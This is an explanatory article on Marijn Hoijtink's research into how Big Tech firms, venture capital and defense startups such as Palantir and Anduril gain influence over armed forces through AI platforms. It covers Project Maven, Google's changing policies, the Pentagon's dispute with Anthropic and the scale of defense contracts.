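# Marijn Hoijtink on the tech industry, venture capital and defense startups in military AI

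## Who is Marijn Hoijtink, and how does she study the companies behind military AI?

Marijn Hoijtink is a political scientist at the University of Antwerp, in Belgium, who studies military technology and the companies that make it. Her recent work is about artificial intelligence (AI) for armed forces, such as programs that pick out vehicles in drone footage or merge reports from many sensors into one picture for a commander. Armed forces still buy most of their equipment from specialized arms manufacturers, but much of the AI they want comes from civilian technology companies such as Google and Microsoft and from young firms that depend on investors' money. Hoijtink asks how these companies gain influence over the way armed forces think and fight, and how that affects democratic control of war.

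### From airport scanners to military AI

Hoijtink studied security as a business before she studied AI. As a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam, she researched the convergence of security and commerce in everyday life, according to her author's note in the journal *Krisis*. In *Capitalizing on emergence* (2014), published in *Security Dialogue*, she examined how the European Commission tried to build a market for "civil" security equipment, such as explosives detectors for airports and sensors for borders. She conducted 24 interviews with officials, industry representatives and journalists, and observed how the equipment was sold at trade shows.

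That article illustrates her concern with an advisory group that the Commission convened in 2003 to set priorities for security research. Eight of its members were chairmen or chief executives of companies such as Thales and BAE Systems, and four sat in the European Parliament. The group's 2004 report described threats as fluid and hard to predict, and recommended more investment in security technology, which companies represented in the group stood to sell. Between 2007 and 2013 the EU put €1.4 billion into security research.

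In Hoijtink's account, industry did not always get its way. Airports and transport operators, the intended customers, often refused to buy, and Commission departments responsible for a single sector, such as transport, objected that developing a market would not solve their problems. She found the market distinctive because it rested on guesses about both future threats and future profits.

She received her doctorate in January 2016 for *Securing the European ‘Homeland’* (2016), a thesis on profit, risk and authority. Its main distinction is between privatization, in which a company takes over a task from the state, and what she calls marketization. The state may keep the task under marketization, but officials come to treat security technology as a matter of trade and market growth, so the institutions that handle trade and finance gain power. The idea applies well to military AI, since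 a defense ministry can keep all its formal powers while its suppliers' commercial plans shape what it can buy.

As an assistant professor at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, she turned to studying weapons. In her project Deadly Design, funded by the Dutch Research Council, she studied the engineers who develop autonomous weapons. The research group Intimacies of Remote Warfare ran a related project jointly with hers, on the military use of prototypes. Through it she worked with Lauren Gould of Utrecht University, and the two have collaborated often since.

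Hoijtink leads the PLATFORM WARS project at the University of Antwerp. The Research Foundation – Flanders (FWO), a public funder, gave it €812,370 under its Odysseus program, according to FWO's *Resultaten Odysseusprogramma 2023*. On her university profile, she writes that her team traces new technology companies and their platforms, infrastructures and ideologies to understand the companies' arrangements with the military and to find ways to regulate AI platforms in war. The project's abstract names Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Amazon as the companies to watch, but in her later writing she gives at least as much space to smaller firms that specialize in defense.

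Hoijtink draws her questions from two academic fields. Scholars in critical security studies start from the observation that someone has to describe a problem as a threat before soldiers or scanners can become the answer to it, and they ask who has the power to do so. The advisory group of 2003 is one example. Science and technology studies examines how people's choices shape a technology and how the technology then changes what people do. Deadly Design dealt mostly with how choices shape technology. An engineer who settles a technical question about an autonomous weapon may also be settling whom it can attack and when, and Hoijtink wanted to show that such judgments are political. In PLATFORM WARS she also studies how companies' products change the way armed forces think about and practice war, and the way governments regulate it.

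### What her evidence can show

Companies and armed forces keep much of their business secret, which limits how anyone can study it. In *‘Prototype warfare’*, Hoijtink (2022) traced the practice of fielding unfinished systems. She used policy documents, speeches, blogs, defense magazines, recordings of trade show panels and material from freedom of information requests, and concentrated on the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands.

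For *Machine Learning and the Platformization of the Military*, Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld (2022) studied TensorFlow, Google's free software for building machine-learning programs. They read its guide, glossary and tutorials, watched recordings of its conferences, and took an online course, "AI for everyone". They chose a commercial product partly because outsiders can rarely get access to the software that armed forces develop for themselves. The two contributed equally, according to a note in van Hardeveld (2025), *Google's expansion into security*, a doctoral thesis that includes the article as a chapter.

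This material is good evidence of how generals and executives justify and organize military AI, including the offices they open and the promises they make. If generals in three countries say that units should fail early and learn fast, their speeches suggest a shared way of thinking. Speeches can't show how often a system finds the right target, or whether a commander would have decided differently without a company's software.

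Trade shows also create a selection problem, because they attract sellers and enthusiasts, and officers who think military AI is overblown seldom give talks about it. Hoijtink partly acknowledges this. She notes that Western armed forces do not all think alike, and says she does not offer a full survey of the prototypes in use, because the projects keep changing and oversight of military practice is weak. In *Platforms on the Frontline*, Hoijtink and van der Kist (2025) also warn readers to separate companies' promotional visions from what soldiers actually use in battle.

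Sometimes the missing information is central to a case. Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld could not establish what Google did for Project Maven, a program that the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) began in 2017 to detect objects in drone footage. Google's engineers may have written algorithms for it or done little more than explain the TensorFlow manual. The article's figure for the accuracy of Maven's early algorithms comes from two other writers, Clarke and Shultz.

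Interviews and fieldwork could get closer to practice, as they did in her study of the Commission. In a project with Gould that runs from 2025 to 2029, she plans to follow military algorithms used in Ukraine and Gaza from their development to their effects on civilians. According to Utrecht University's announcement, *FWO Research Project grant*, the project will produce original data on the programmers, startups and technology firms involved. Her main publications on the companies predate the project's results and rely largely on public documents.

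### The companies, their customers and their investors

Big Tech means the largest technology companies, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Their business is mainly civilian, with armies among many customers. Defense startups are young companies, usually funded by venture capital, that build technology mainly for armed forces. Examples are Anduril and Shield AI in the United States and Helsing in Europe. Hoijtink and van der Kist also put Palantir, a data-analysis company, in this group. It fits poorly because it outgrew its dependence on venture capital long ago and now belongs to the S&P 500, an index of large, publicly traded American companies.

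Prime contractors are the large traditional arms companies, such as Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, that hold the main contracts with defense ministries. They still receive most of the money. Hoijtink and van der Kist cite an estimate by the scholar Roberto González that US military and intelligence agencies awarded major technology companies at least $53 billion in contracts between 2019 and 2022. They compare this with US military spending of $916 billion in 2023 alone. The comparison is rough, because military spending also covers soldiers' pay and fuel, but it is enough to show that any influence the newcomers have does not come from their share of the budget.

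Defense ministries do more than buy from these companies. The Pentagon set up an innovation office headquartered in Silicon Valley to bring technology companies closer to the armed forces, and NATO has created its own innovation fund. Hoijtink mentions both in a section she wrote alone for *Myth, Power, and Agency*, a set of essays by seven scholars (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025). She also points to Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google and now leads a think tank that aims to bring Silicon Valley's technology and thinking to the US military. One of his own ventures, White Stork, tests drone prototypes at the front in Ukraine. The same person can therefore advise on policy and have a business interest in the outcome.

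Private investors mostly invest in the sector through venture capital. The managers of a venture capital fund collect money from wealthy people and institutions, buy shares in young companies, and hope that a few grow enough to cover the losses on the many that fail. Suppose a fund has $100 million and buys 20 stakes at $5 million each. Twelve of the companies fail and return nothing. Six return what the fund paid for them, a total of $30 million. The last two must bring in $70 million, seven times their cost, for the fund to break even. If its backers expect to triple their money, those two must bring in $270 million, or 27 times their cost.

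The fund's managers cannot know in advance which two companies these will be, so each company they back has to look capable of enormous growth. A sound engineering firm that doubles in value over ten years is a success by ordinary standards, but it would return $10 million and barely change the fund's overall result. The fund needs companies that can multiply their sales quickly, and software companies are well placed to do so because another copy of a program costs almost nothing to make.

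Hoijtink has written only short passages on venture capital. In the 2022 article on prototypes, she lists venture capitalists with soldiers and startups as partners in military experiments. In her section of *Myth, Power, and Agency*, she counts them among those who enlarge the market for defense technology by praising experimentation. She and van der Kist argue that defense startups that moved early raise the most venture capital and can use it to buy up competitors. None of these passages covers a particular fund or gives figures for its holdings. She and van der Kist refer readers to Elke Schwarz, a political theorist who has written about the investment boom at more length.

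### What a platform is

A platform, as Hoijtink uses the word, is software on which others build and connect their own tools, under rules that its owner sets. Android, Google's system for mobile phones, is a familiar case: thousands of companies write apps for it, and Google decides on what terms. (Soldiers also say "platform" for a ship, aircraft or vehicle that carries weapons, an older sense of the word that has nothing to do with software.)

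The connecting part is the application programming interface, or API, a set of rules by which one program can request data or a task from another. A small firm might have a program that spots damaged bridges in aerial photographs. If an army already runs a software platform, the firm does not have to build a map, a log-in system or a link to the drones. Its program requests the photographs through the API and sends back the location of each damaged bridge, which an officer sees on the same screen as everything else. The firm does not need to know how the rest of the platform works, but it does need permission from the platform's owner, who can change the rules, charge for access or withdraw it.

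Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld take the idea of this double character from scholars of digital media. Anne Helmond, who studied how Facebook spread into the rest of the web, described how a platform extends its functions to many outside developers and brings data back in a form its owner can use. Jean-Christophe Plantin, Carl Lagoze and Paul Edwards treated the API as a means of governing, because it sets who may see which data and on what conditions. Tarleton Gillespie examined the word "platform", which lets a company present itself as a neutral go-between even as it steers what people do.

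Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld are cautious about applying these ideas to machine learning. Social media companies make money by connecting users with advertisers. Google's TensorFlow, by contrast, is free to download, and anyone may run and modify it without sending data to Google. Google gains in other ways. Outside developers contribute improvements, Google's employees lead the review of major new features, and the company strengthens its position in the field. Defense startups differ from both because they sell their platforms to armed forces under contract.

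### Her main works on these companies

The University of Antwerp lists the two pieces from 2026 among Hoijtink's publications without naming the authors, so either may have co-authors.

- **2022:** *Machine Learning and the Platformization of the Military*, on TensorFlow and the Pentagon; with Planqué-van Hardeveld.
- **2022:** *‘Prototype warfare’*, on experiment as a way of waging war; by Hoijtink alone.
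- **February 2025:** *Platforms on the Frontline*, on defense startups and their software; with Jasper van der Kist.
- **August 2025:** *Myth, Power, and Agency*, with six co-authors; the section on Ukraine and the "global war lab" is hers alone.
- **March 2026:** "De militaire rol van AI-bedrijven", a piece in the Belgian newspaper *De Standaard* on the military role of AI companies.
- **2026:** "The rise of the tech oligarchy and its military entanglements", in the journal *Science as Culture*.

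## What changed between the Google protests of 2018 and today's open work for the military?

In 2018 Google gave up a Pentagon contract after its employees objected, but in 2026 it signed a much broader one despite their objections. Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld's article on TensorFlow covers the first years of this period. It focuses less on the protest than on what the Pentagon had wanted from Google and what both sides did after the contract ended.

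### The Maven contract

Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced Project Maven in April 2017. Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who ran it, described it as a pilot that would start the use of AI across the rest of the Pentagon. Google's role was secret at first. According to van Hardeveld, whose thesis covers the controversy in more detail than the joint article, the contract required both parties to agree on any press release.

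Employees leaked the details to the press in March 2018. Within weeks, more than 4,000 of their colleagues had signed a letter saying that "Google should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen engineers resigned, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Google Employees Push Back on Government Surveillance Contracts*. Google replied that it was only supplying open-source TensorFlow software to help recognize objects in unclassified data, and that the uses were "non-offensive". The employees argued that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it for attacks.

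TensorFlow is free, so Google's defense leaves open what else the Pentagon was paying for. Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld cite a news report suggesting that Google was configuring the software for Maven, but Google's exact role and the categories of object the system was meant to detect remain unknown.

Google played down the Maven contract as worth "only" $9 million, but internal emails published by the technology site Gizmodo showed that senior managers expected it to grow to as much as $250 million. The managers evidently also saw Maven as a way into a market, since they considered it "directly related" to the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a far larger cloud computing contract for which Google was competing with other Big Tech companies.

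In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and it later withdrew its bid for JEDI. It also published AI principles, promising not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Some employees, including one who spoke to Hendrix, remember this as a ban on all military use, but the promise was narrower and left Google free to sell the Pentagon much else.

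Maven continued without Google. Palantir now supplies its main software, the Maven Smart System, and in 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for another $2.3 billion to expand it, according to *what palantir ceos manifesto tells us* (2026), an article on the company's politics.

### Why the Pentagon wanted a platform

Maven needed models that learn from labeled examples, such as thousands of video frames in which someone has drawn a box around each truck and marked it "truck". The Pentagon had huge amounts of drone video, but very little of it was labeled. Some footage was also unsuitable. In one project, video from Reaper drones had position data burned into the picture, and the numbers and letters kept interfering with the algorithm.

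The data sat in separate, unconnected systems. Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld quote Clarke and Shultz's account of how material was handled after it arrived in Tampa, Florida. Staff copied it from hard drives to a repository, and reviewers picked out what was useful. Staff then moved it to a second system for labeling, copied it back onto portable media, and took it to the laboratory that made the algorithms.

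The first results were poor. The software could draw boxes around vehicles, buildings and people and place them on a map, but it was only about 50% accurate and had difficulty telling men, women and children apart. If half the boxes are wrong, an analyst has to check all of them, and much of the time saved is lost.

The models also needed constant retraining. Shanahan recalled that when his team first used an algorithm in Afghanistan, it did not recognize women in full-length burkas, because the training data had included none. The team added the new images, retrained the algorithm, and did the same each time users found another fault. This repeated retraining also makes Maven a case of what Hoijtink calls prototype warfare. The team at first thought it only had to choose the best algorithms, but it came to want a common platform for collecting users' corrections and producing retrained models.

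TensorFlow offered much of this ready-made. Its users can adapt datasets that others have labeled and models that others have trained. This can save a lot of computing. Google's image-recognition model NASNet took thousands of hours to train on specialized chips, but a TensorFlow user can start from the finished model. Other tools shrink a model until it runs on a small device. An organization can therefore keep its data and building blocks in one place while many scattered groups use them to build and retrain models. Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld call the spread of this arrangement the platformization of the military.

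The Pentagon then built such platforms itself. In 2019 its AI center began work on the Joint Common Foundation, a shared collection of data, code libraries and tools that opened in early 2021. The Army developed Coeus and the Air Force developed Platform One, and officials hoped to join all of these into a "platform-of-platforms". Some officers imagined a "soldier coder" who would rework algorithms close to the front line.

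The account of Maven's difficulties is convincing because much of it comes from people who had worked with the data. The claim that TensorFlow "served as a model" for the Pentagon's platforms has less support. It rests on the order of events and the similarity between the two, and officials could have taken the idea from any large company that shared machine-learning tools among its teams. The article also does not date Maven's field trials or Google's contract, so readers cannot tell which setbacks led the Pentagon to Google and which came later.

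Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld also raise the concern that when the Pentagon uses TensorFlow, the outside programmers who improve it in their own time become contributors to military technology, mostly without knowing it. These volunteers agreed to a license that lets others use and change their code, but few of them can have expected it to be used on drone footage.

### Labelbox and Google's return

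Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld argue that after the protests, Google chose to work for the military indirectly, through startups. The public pays less attention to these firms because people do not use their products every day. Their example is Labelbox, which sells a platform for labeling training data. In 2019 Labelbox received $10 million from Gradient Ventures, a venture capital fund owned by Google, and in May 2020 it won a contract with the US Air Force.

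Gradient's investment in Labelbox a year before the military contract does not show a strategy. Hospitals and carmakers also need labeled data, so Gradient had ordinary commercial reasons to invest, and nothing in the example indicates that its managers expected the Air Force to become a customer. The article also credits the whole $10 million to Gradient, although several investors usually share a funding round of that size. An instruction from Google's management, or a finding that Gradient backed more military suppliers than similar funds did, would be good evidence of a strategy, but the article provides neither.

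A stronger example than Labelbox comes from *The Intercept*, an investigative news site, which reported that Google was giving startups money, engineering help and access to its own training data, and that some of them supplied machine learning to the military. Van Hardeveld adds that employees leaked information about how Google remained tied to Maven through its venture capital arm. This establishes that Google kept a connection to military AI after it had publicly withdrawn. Google may have chosen this indirect route to avoid attention, but that is only a reasonable guess.

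The guess fits the following years less well, because Google soon took military work under its own name. After members of the US government questioned its loyalty, executives said they were eager to be a military partner. The company won a multimillion-dollar contract with the Pentagon's innovation office in Silicon Valley. The contract included speech-recognition software built with TensorFlow. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government and military. When employees held sit-ins against Nimbus in April 2024, Google fired 28 of them and then roughly 20 more, according to Hendrix.

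### New rules, and a contract for "any lawful purpose"

Other companies also dropped their bans on military use. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. That December it announced that it would work with Anduril on defenses against drones, and in June 2025 it won a $200 million Pentagon contract, as Fang notes in *Silicon Valley Goes To War*. Meta had barred military use of Llama, its family of downloadable AI models, but in November 2024 it opened the models to US defense agencies and their contractors. Google deleted its promise on weapons and surveillance in February 2025.

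Google took its largest step in spring 2026, when it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that OpenAI, Elon Musk's company xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. Under the contract, Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts say this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, reads the contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards if they block something lawful that the government wants to do. In 2018 Google had defended Maven by saying that it involved unclassified data and non-offensive uses, but neither limit applies now.

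Close to 600 employees signed an open letter when news of the deal leaked, and by early May 2026 about 1,000 had signed, a quarter of the total in 2018. Management told staff that Google "proudly" works with the US military. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff's position. She added that after 2018 the company had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which makes it harder to organize. Google's managers could also point out that nearly all their competitors had accepted the same terms, and that the one company to refuse was facing consequences for it.

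### Anthropic's refusal

That company was Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude. In July 2025 it signed a Pentagon deal worth up to $200 million and called it "a new chapter" in its support for national security, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026). But Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

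In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept, and it refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from a court opinion. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered the Pentagon's contractors to end all business with it, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). OpenAI signed its own contract within hours, according to Goutbeek's *The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for opposing killer robots. Europe must respond* (2026). After customers and staff protested, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for a deal he called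 "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

In court, the government framed the dispute as a matter of trust. Its lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic answered that it had no "kill switch" and could not see what the Pentagon did with a model after deployment, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports. It added that the Pentagon could test each model beforehand. The first part of this answer deals with models already in use, but the judges who sided with the government were also worried about the next version, which Anthropic would design before anyone at the Pentagon saw it.

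The courts have disagreed. In the summer of 2026 a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing its views on AI. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under a different law. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, explains that the Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that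 the full court would probably rehear the case.

The *De Standaard* piece on AI companies appeared on March 17, 2026, less than three weeks after Hegseth's announcement. The University of Antwerp lists it with a subtitle that translates as "war as a digital service". Hoijtink has also discussed these companies on a Dutch radio program. According to a summary by Intimacies of Remote Warfare, she spoke of a "military-industrial-commercial complex" and stressed the role of Google, Microsoft and Palantir in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

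### The case for supplying the military, and the case against

Google justified ending its weapons pledge by citing a global competition in which "democracies should lead". Other executives similarly argue that AI will matter a great deal in war and that China will use it whatever American engineers decide, so refusing would only leave democratic countries with worse tools. Anduril complained in 2022 that a Tesla contained more AI than any US military vehicle. Fang thinks the patriotism may be sincere but is also self-serving. He finds no definitive evidence that China's leaders prioritize the race for superhuman AI that some of these executives describe.

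Another argument is about who should decide how the military uses AI. A Washington Times (2026) commentary on the Anthropic dispute questioned whether a contractor should be able to veto military missions. The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author, Sanders, have little faith in either side and also want the decision out of companies' hands. In *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026), they argue that if the public finds mass surveillance or autonomous warfare unacceptable, it needs new laws against them.

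The employees who object argue that a general-purpose model can serve almost any end, and that the people who improve it cannot see what the Pentagon does with it on a classified network. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, told Nolan that nobody had specifically trained or evaluated the models for such uses. He conceded that they are still too large and slow to run on a drone, but he worried about the precedent, because Google would find it hard to tighten its terms once more capable systems arrived. Legal experts also point to a gap in the law that lets US agencies buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyze it with AI, which can amount to mass surveillance while remaining lawful.

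The argument about democracies is a good reason to supply the Pentagon with something, but it does not settle the terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants democracies to stay ahead of China in AI, yet he refused terms allowing "any lawful use". The employees' case is weakened by the fact that one company's refusal may only move the work elsewhere, as happened with Maven. Their argument about the law is stronger. Legislation of the kind Schneier and Sanders want would answer much of their objection, but until it exists, a contract is often the only place to limit how the military uses AI.

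### Did the companies change their minds?

Fang describes the present mood as a return to the past. Before the personal computer, the missile and satellite maker Lockheed was the largest employer in Santa Clara County, the heart of Silicon Valley. Contracts also make the years after Maven look less like a retreat. The $53 billion in military and intelligence contracts mentioned earlier dates from 2019 to 2022, when the industry was supposedly keeping its distance, although the total does not show what Google earned.

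Google's management seems to have changed little in its interest in military work. Managers were hoping for $250 million before the protest, and the company was seeking Pentagon work again a year after it. Van Hardeveld concludes that the commercial opportunities seem to outweigh the risk to Google's reputation among its employees. The evidence for a real change is stronger at OpenAI and Meta. Each dropped a written ban on military use, and no one has shown that either was pursuing military contracts while its ban was in force.

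The companies' circumstances also changed. The value of US federal AI contracts rose from $355 million to $4.6 billion between 2022 and 2023, almost entirely because of the Pentagon, according to Phenomenal World (2026). Employees lost much of their power to object, and after February 2026 a company that insisted on limits risked losing its government business. In a 2022 article, Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld described Big Tech as "deeply concerned" about how the public saw its military work, and they gave that concern as the reason Google used startups. A company that tells its staff it is proud to work with the military needs intermediaries less. If working through startups was a strategy at all, it was probably limited to the first few years after Maven.

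## How do venture capital and software platforms give defense startups influence over armed forces?

Palantir and Anduril sought military work from the start and never retreated from it. In *Platforms on the Frontline*, Hoijtink and van der Kist argue that such companies have influence over armed forces because the military comes to depend on their software and because the companies help convince it that it needs the software.

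### From investors' money to lock-in

The argument about dependence starts with early movers such as Anduril, Shield AI and Rebellion Defense, which attract the most venture capital. Their platforms combine data from many sensors and weapons, and other firms build tools on them. Every new user makes a platform more useful to the others, which economists call a network effect. When the leaders buy smaller rivals, they can connect those firms' products to their own platforms. Eventually, too much depends on a platform for the military to stop using it.

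Anduril's platform, Lattice, brings data from separately built systems into one interface. Outside developers can write programs for it with a kit that Anduril provides. The company also makes military equipment, or buys firms that make it, and uses the equipment to introduce Lattice, so a unit that only wanted a drone may also acquire the beginnings of a platform. Hoijtink and van der Kist quote a description of this hardware as a "Trojan horse" that gets the software through the Pentagon's front door.

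Palantir relies more on people, placing "forward deployed" engineers with the Pentagon to train staff and adapt the software to the customer's needs. The more closely the software fits the way a headquarters works, the more a competitor would have to learn before replacing it. In its 2020 share prospectus, quoted in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (Schwarz, 2025), Palantir wrote that it was working toward becoming "the central operating system for all US defense programs".

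A hypothetical example shows why an army might accept such an arrangement. Suppose it has ten systems and wants each to exchange data with all the others. Linking every pair directly takes 45 connections, while linking each system to one platform takes ten. Adding an eleventh system would take ten new connections with direct links, but only one with the platform.

Now suppose that each connection costs $2 million, so the platform saves the army $70 million. The same connections also lock the army in, because moving to a competitor's platform later would mean rebuilding all ten for $20 million. If the competitor's software is just as good and costs the same, the first supplier can raise its price by almost $20 million before the army would save money by switching. The cost of retraining soldiers and rewriting the tools that other firms built for the old platform would let the supplier raise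 its price further.

Schwarz also gives a financial explanation for the purchase of rivals, which Hoijtink and van der Kist leave out. Investors in a startup eventually have to sell their shares, often to a larger company. A trade report that Schwarz quotes puts the usual multiple at 10 or 15 for a software firm but only one or two in defense, because prime contractors' share prices fall if they pay more. Few startups reach the stock market. Once a startup like Anduril is rich enough to buy others, it gives their investors a better way to cash out, which makes it easier to raise money for new startups.

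### Persuading the customer

Hoijtink and van der Kist take much of their argument about persuasion from Schwarz and González, and they also use González's estimate of technology contracts. One common story is that the United States must win a technological race with China to defend democracy. Another is that the Pentagon has relied too long on a few prime contractors and their large, expensive weapons, and that free competition would bring it cheaper, autonomous weapons. The companies also promise that enough data and AI will let commanders see the whole battlefield.

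Hoijtink and van der Kist give the example of a Palantir video from April 2023, in which a fictional officer watching Eastern Europe uses a chatbot to plan and order military action. They object that the video leaves out the known problems with such models, including their unpredictability and people's tendency to trust a machine's answer. They also mention Defense Llama, which the startup Scale AI developed with Meta. Experts who saw an online demonstration of its advice on an airstrike told *The Intercept* that the answers were "worthless" and "irresponsible".

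Hoijtink and van der Kist add that software can make these beliefs harder to change. If a screen combines every report into one tidy picture, a commander may forget how much is missing from it. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence from officers who use the systems. Such evidence would have to show that officers with the software are more confident than their information warrants, or more confident than officers without it.

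The companies' sales pitch also describes a real problem. In a 2020 account quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*, Christian Brose, a former Senate official who is now chief strategy officer at Anduril, described service members juggling a dozen chat windows and retyping data from one machine into another. Brose has a commercial interest in the matter, but Project Maven's staff had similar trouble with unconnected systems.

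Schwarz goes further than Hoijtink and van der Kist because she starts with how soon investors want their profits. Opinio Juris' *Unicorns for Uniforms* (2024) notes that investors turned to defense as the extraordinary returns from commercial startups began to decline. A fund that wants its profits within about ten years cannot easily wait up to two years for each contract, so, Schwarz argues, investors set out to change their customer, the military. They lobby, hire former officials, take the Pentagon to court and warn of war with China. A 2021 report by a national commission on AI chaired by Eric Schmidt mentions China 604 times.

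Schwarz argues that this pressure also changes military norms. Officials come to value speed and scale, accept more mistakes and tolerate weaker oversight. She cites Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, who told an event held by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that "moving fast and breaking things is necessary to win wars". Hicks made an exception for the law and the Constitution. Schwarz also suggests that war, or at least embracing its possibility, may be the best catalyst for the growth investors need. Investors can profit from the fear of a crisis whether or not it comes, because they may already have sold their shares.

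Schwarz shows convincingly that investors wanted these changes and worked for them, but it is harder to show that investors caused them. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, nine AI companies with Pentagon business raised their spending on defense lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million over the past decade. The five largest prime contractors still spend far more, so lobbying money alone would not explain why they have reason to fear the newer companies.

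Personal ties may matter more than venture capital or software platforms, since people with industry ties who hold government or military posts do not need to lobby from outside. The under secretary of the Army, Michael Obadal, used to work at Anduril, and the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, co-founded a private equity firm that invests heavily in companies with Pentagon contracts. The Army has also sworn in four technology executives as officers, including Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar.

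Hoijtink and van der Kist returned to the companies' power in "The rise of the tech oligarchy and its military entanglements: a platform approach", published in *Science as Culture* in 2026. The subtitle links the article to their 2025 argument.

### Governments as investors and early customers

As well as facing this pressure, the Pentagon went looking for new suppliers itself, as Hoijtink describes in her 2022 article on prototypes. Its innovation office in Silicon Valley, the Defense Innovation Unit, buys from companies that had never worked for the military. It uses contracts called Other Transactions, which are exempt from most of the usual purchasing rules. The US Air Force has its own innovation office, AFWERX, whose investment fund, AFVentures, tries to attract private money to young companies.

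NATO has set up DIANA, an accelerator for startups, and the Innovation Fund, which Hoijtink mentions elsewhere. When governments buy shares in a company through such a fund, they gain an interest in its success while they are still supposed to judge its products and regulate their use.

Hoijtink discusses Other Transactions as a way to pay for prototypes. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they became so valuable to startups because Congress changed the defense law for 2016 to let the Pentagon move a successful prototype directly into production without another competition. This helps a startup survive the "valley of death", the wait between a working prototype and a contract large enough to sustain the company. It also allows a company chosen for a small trial to make a long-term sale without competing bids. The military can become dependent on a supplier in this way without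 any network effect.

The number of these agreements rose from about 1,700 in 2019 to 7,400 in 2024, when they were worth $18 billion. In 2021 and 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department did not know how many of them it had or which had led to production. Frank Kendall, who once ran Pentagon purchasing, encouraged their use in some cases but warned that they are perfect for "sweetheart deals".

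The Pentagon's innovation unit came well before the investment boom, which weakens the idea that investors remade the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Ash Carter announced it at Stanford University in 2015, two years before Anduril was founded. Carter and his deputy, Robert Work, were already worried that China and Russia were catching up. Investors later pushed hard in a direction that officials had chosen partly for their own reasons.

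### How large is the business?

González's estimate of $53 billion in technology contracts covers four years, but Hoijtink and van der Kist compare it with US military spending for 2023 alone. Spread evenly, the contracts come to about $13 billion a year, or 1.4% of that spending. Hoijtink and van der Kist also use a worldwide figure of $2,443 billion to measure the traditional arms industry, but Schwarz correctly presents it as the world's total military expenditure. González's estimate is about major technology companies, so it is of little use for judging startups.

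According to newer figures in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the five largest prime contractors together receive about a third of the money the Pentagon commits to contracts each year, while the nine AI companies mentioned above had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for their Pentagon work in the last fiscal year, about 0.6% of a budget of nearly $1 trillion. These nine companies are only a small part of the sector, but even several times that amount would be far less than the prime contractors receive.

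Venture capital investment in defense technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025, according to the data firm PitchBook. Estimates depend on what counts as defense, since many of these companies also sell to civilians, but investment is clearly rising. Investors expect much higher sales in the future, so they have a strong reason to press the Pentagon for larger contracts, which supports that part of Schwarz's argument.

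The largest contracts combine many earlier agreements. At the end of July 2025, the U.S. Army (2025) merged 75 contracts involving Palantir's products into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over as many as ten years. In March 2026, the U.S. Army (2026) did the same with more than 120 purchasing arrangements for Anduril's products, with a limit of $20 billion over ten years. According to Nextgov's *Army, Anduril enter into new $20B enterprise agreement* (2026), both agreements fix prices in advance so the Army can buy what it needs when it needs it.

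Neither sum is guaranteed. Anduril's president, Matthew Steckman, told reporters that "there's no money attached to it" (DroneXL, 2026). Even if the Army and other agencies spent the full $20 billion, they would spend an average of $2 billion a year. The agreements matter more for simplifying purchases than for their maximum value. An officer can order more Lattice software at a known price within an existing contract, while a competitor may first have to win a contract.

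### Will a few platforms dominate?

Hoijtink and van der Kist forecast new monopolies, or at least a market controlled by a few companies. They point to Facebook, Uber, Airbnb and Amazon, whose markets have tended that way. They leave open whether the startups will break the dominance of the prime contractors.

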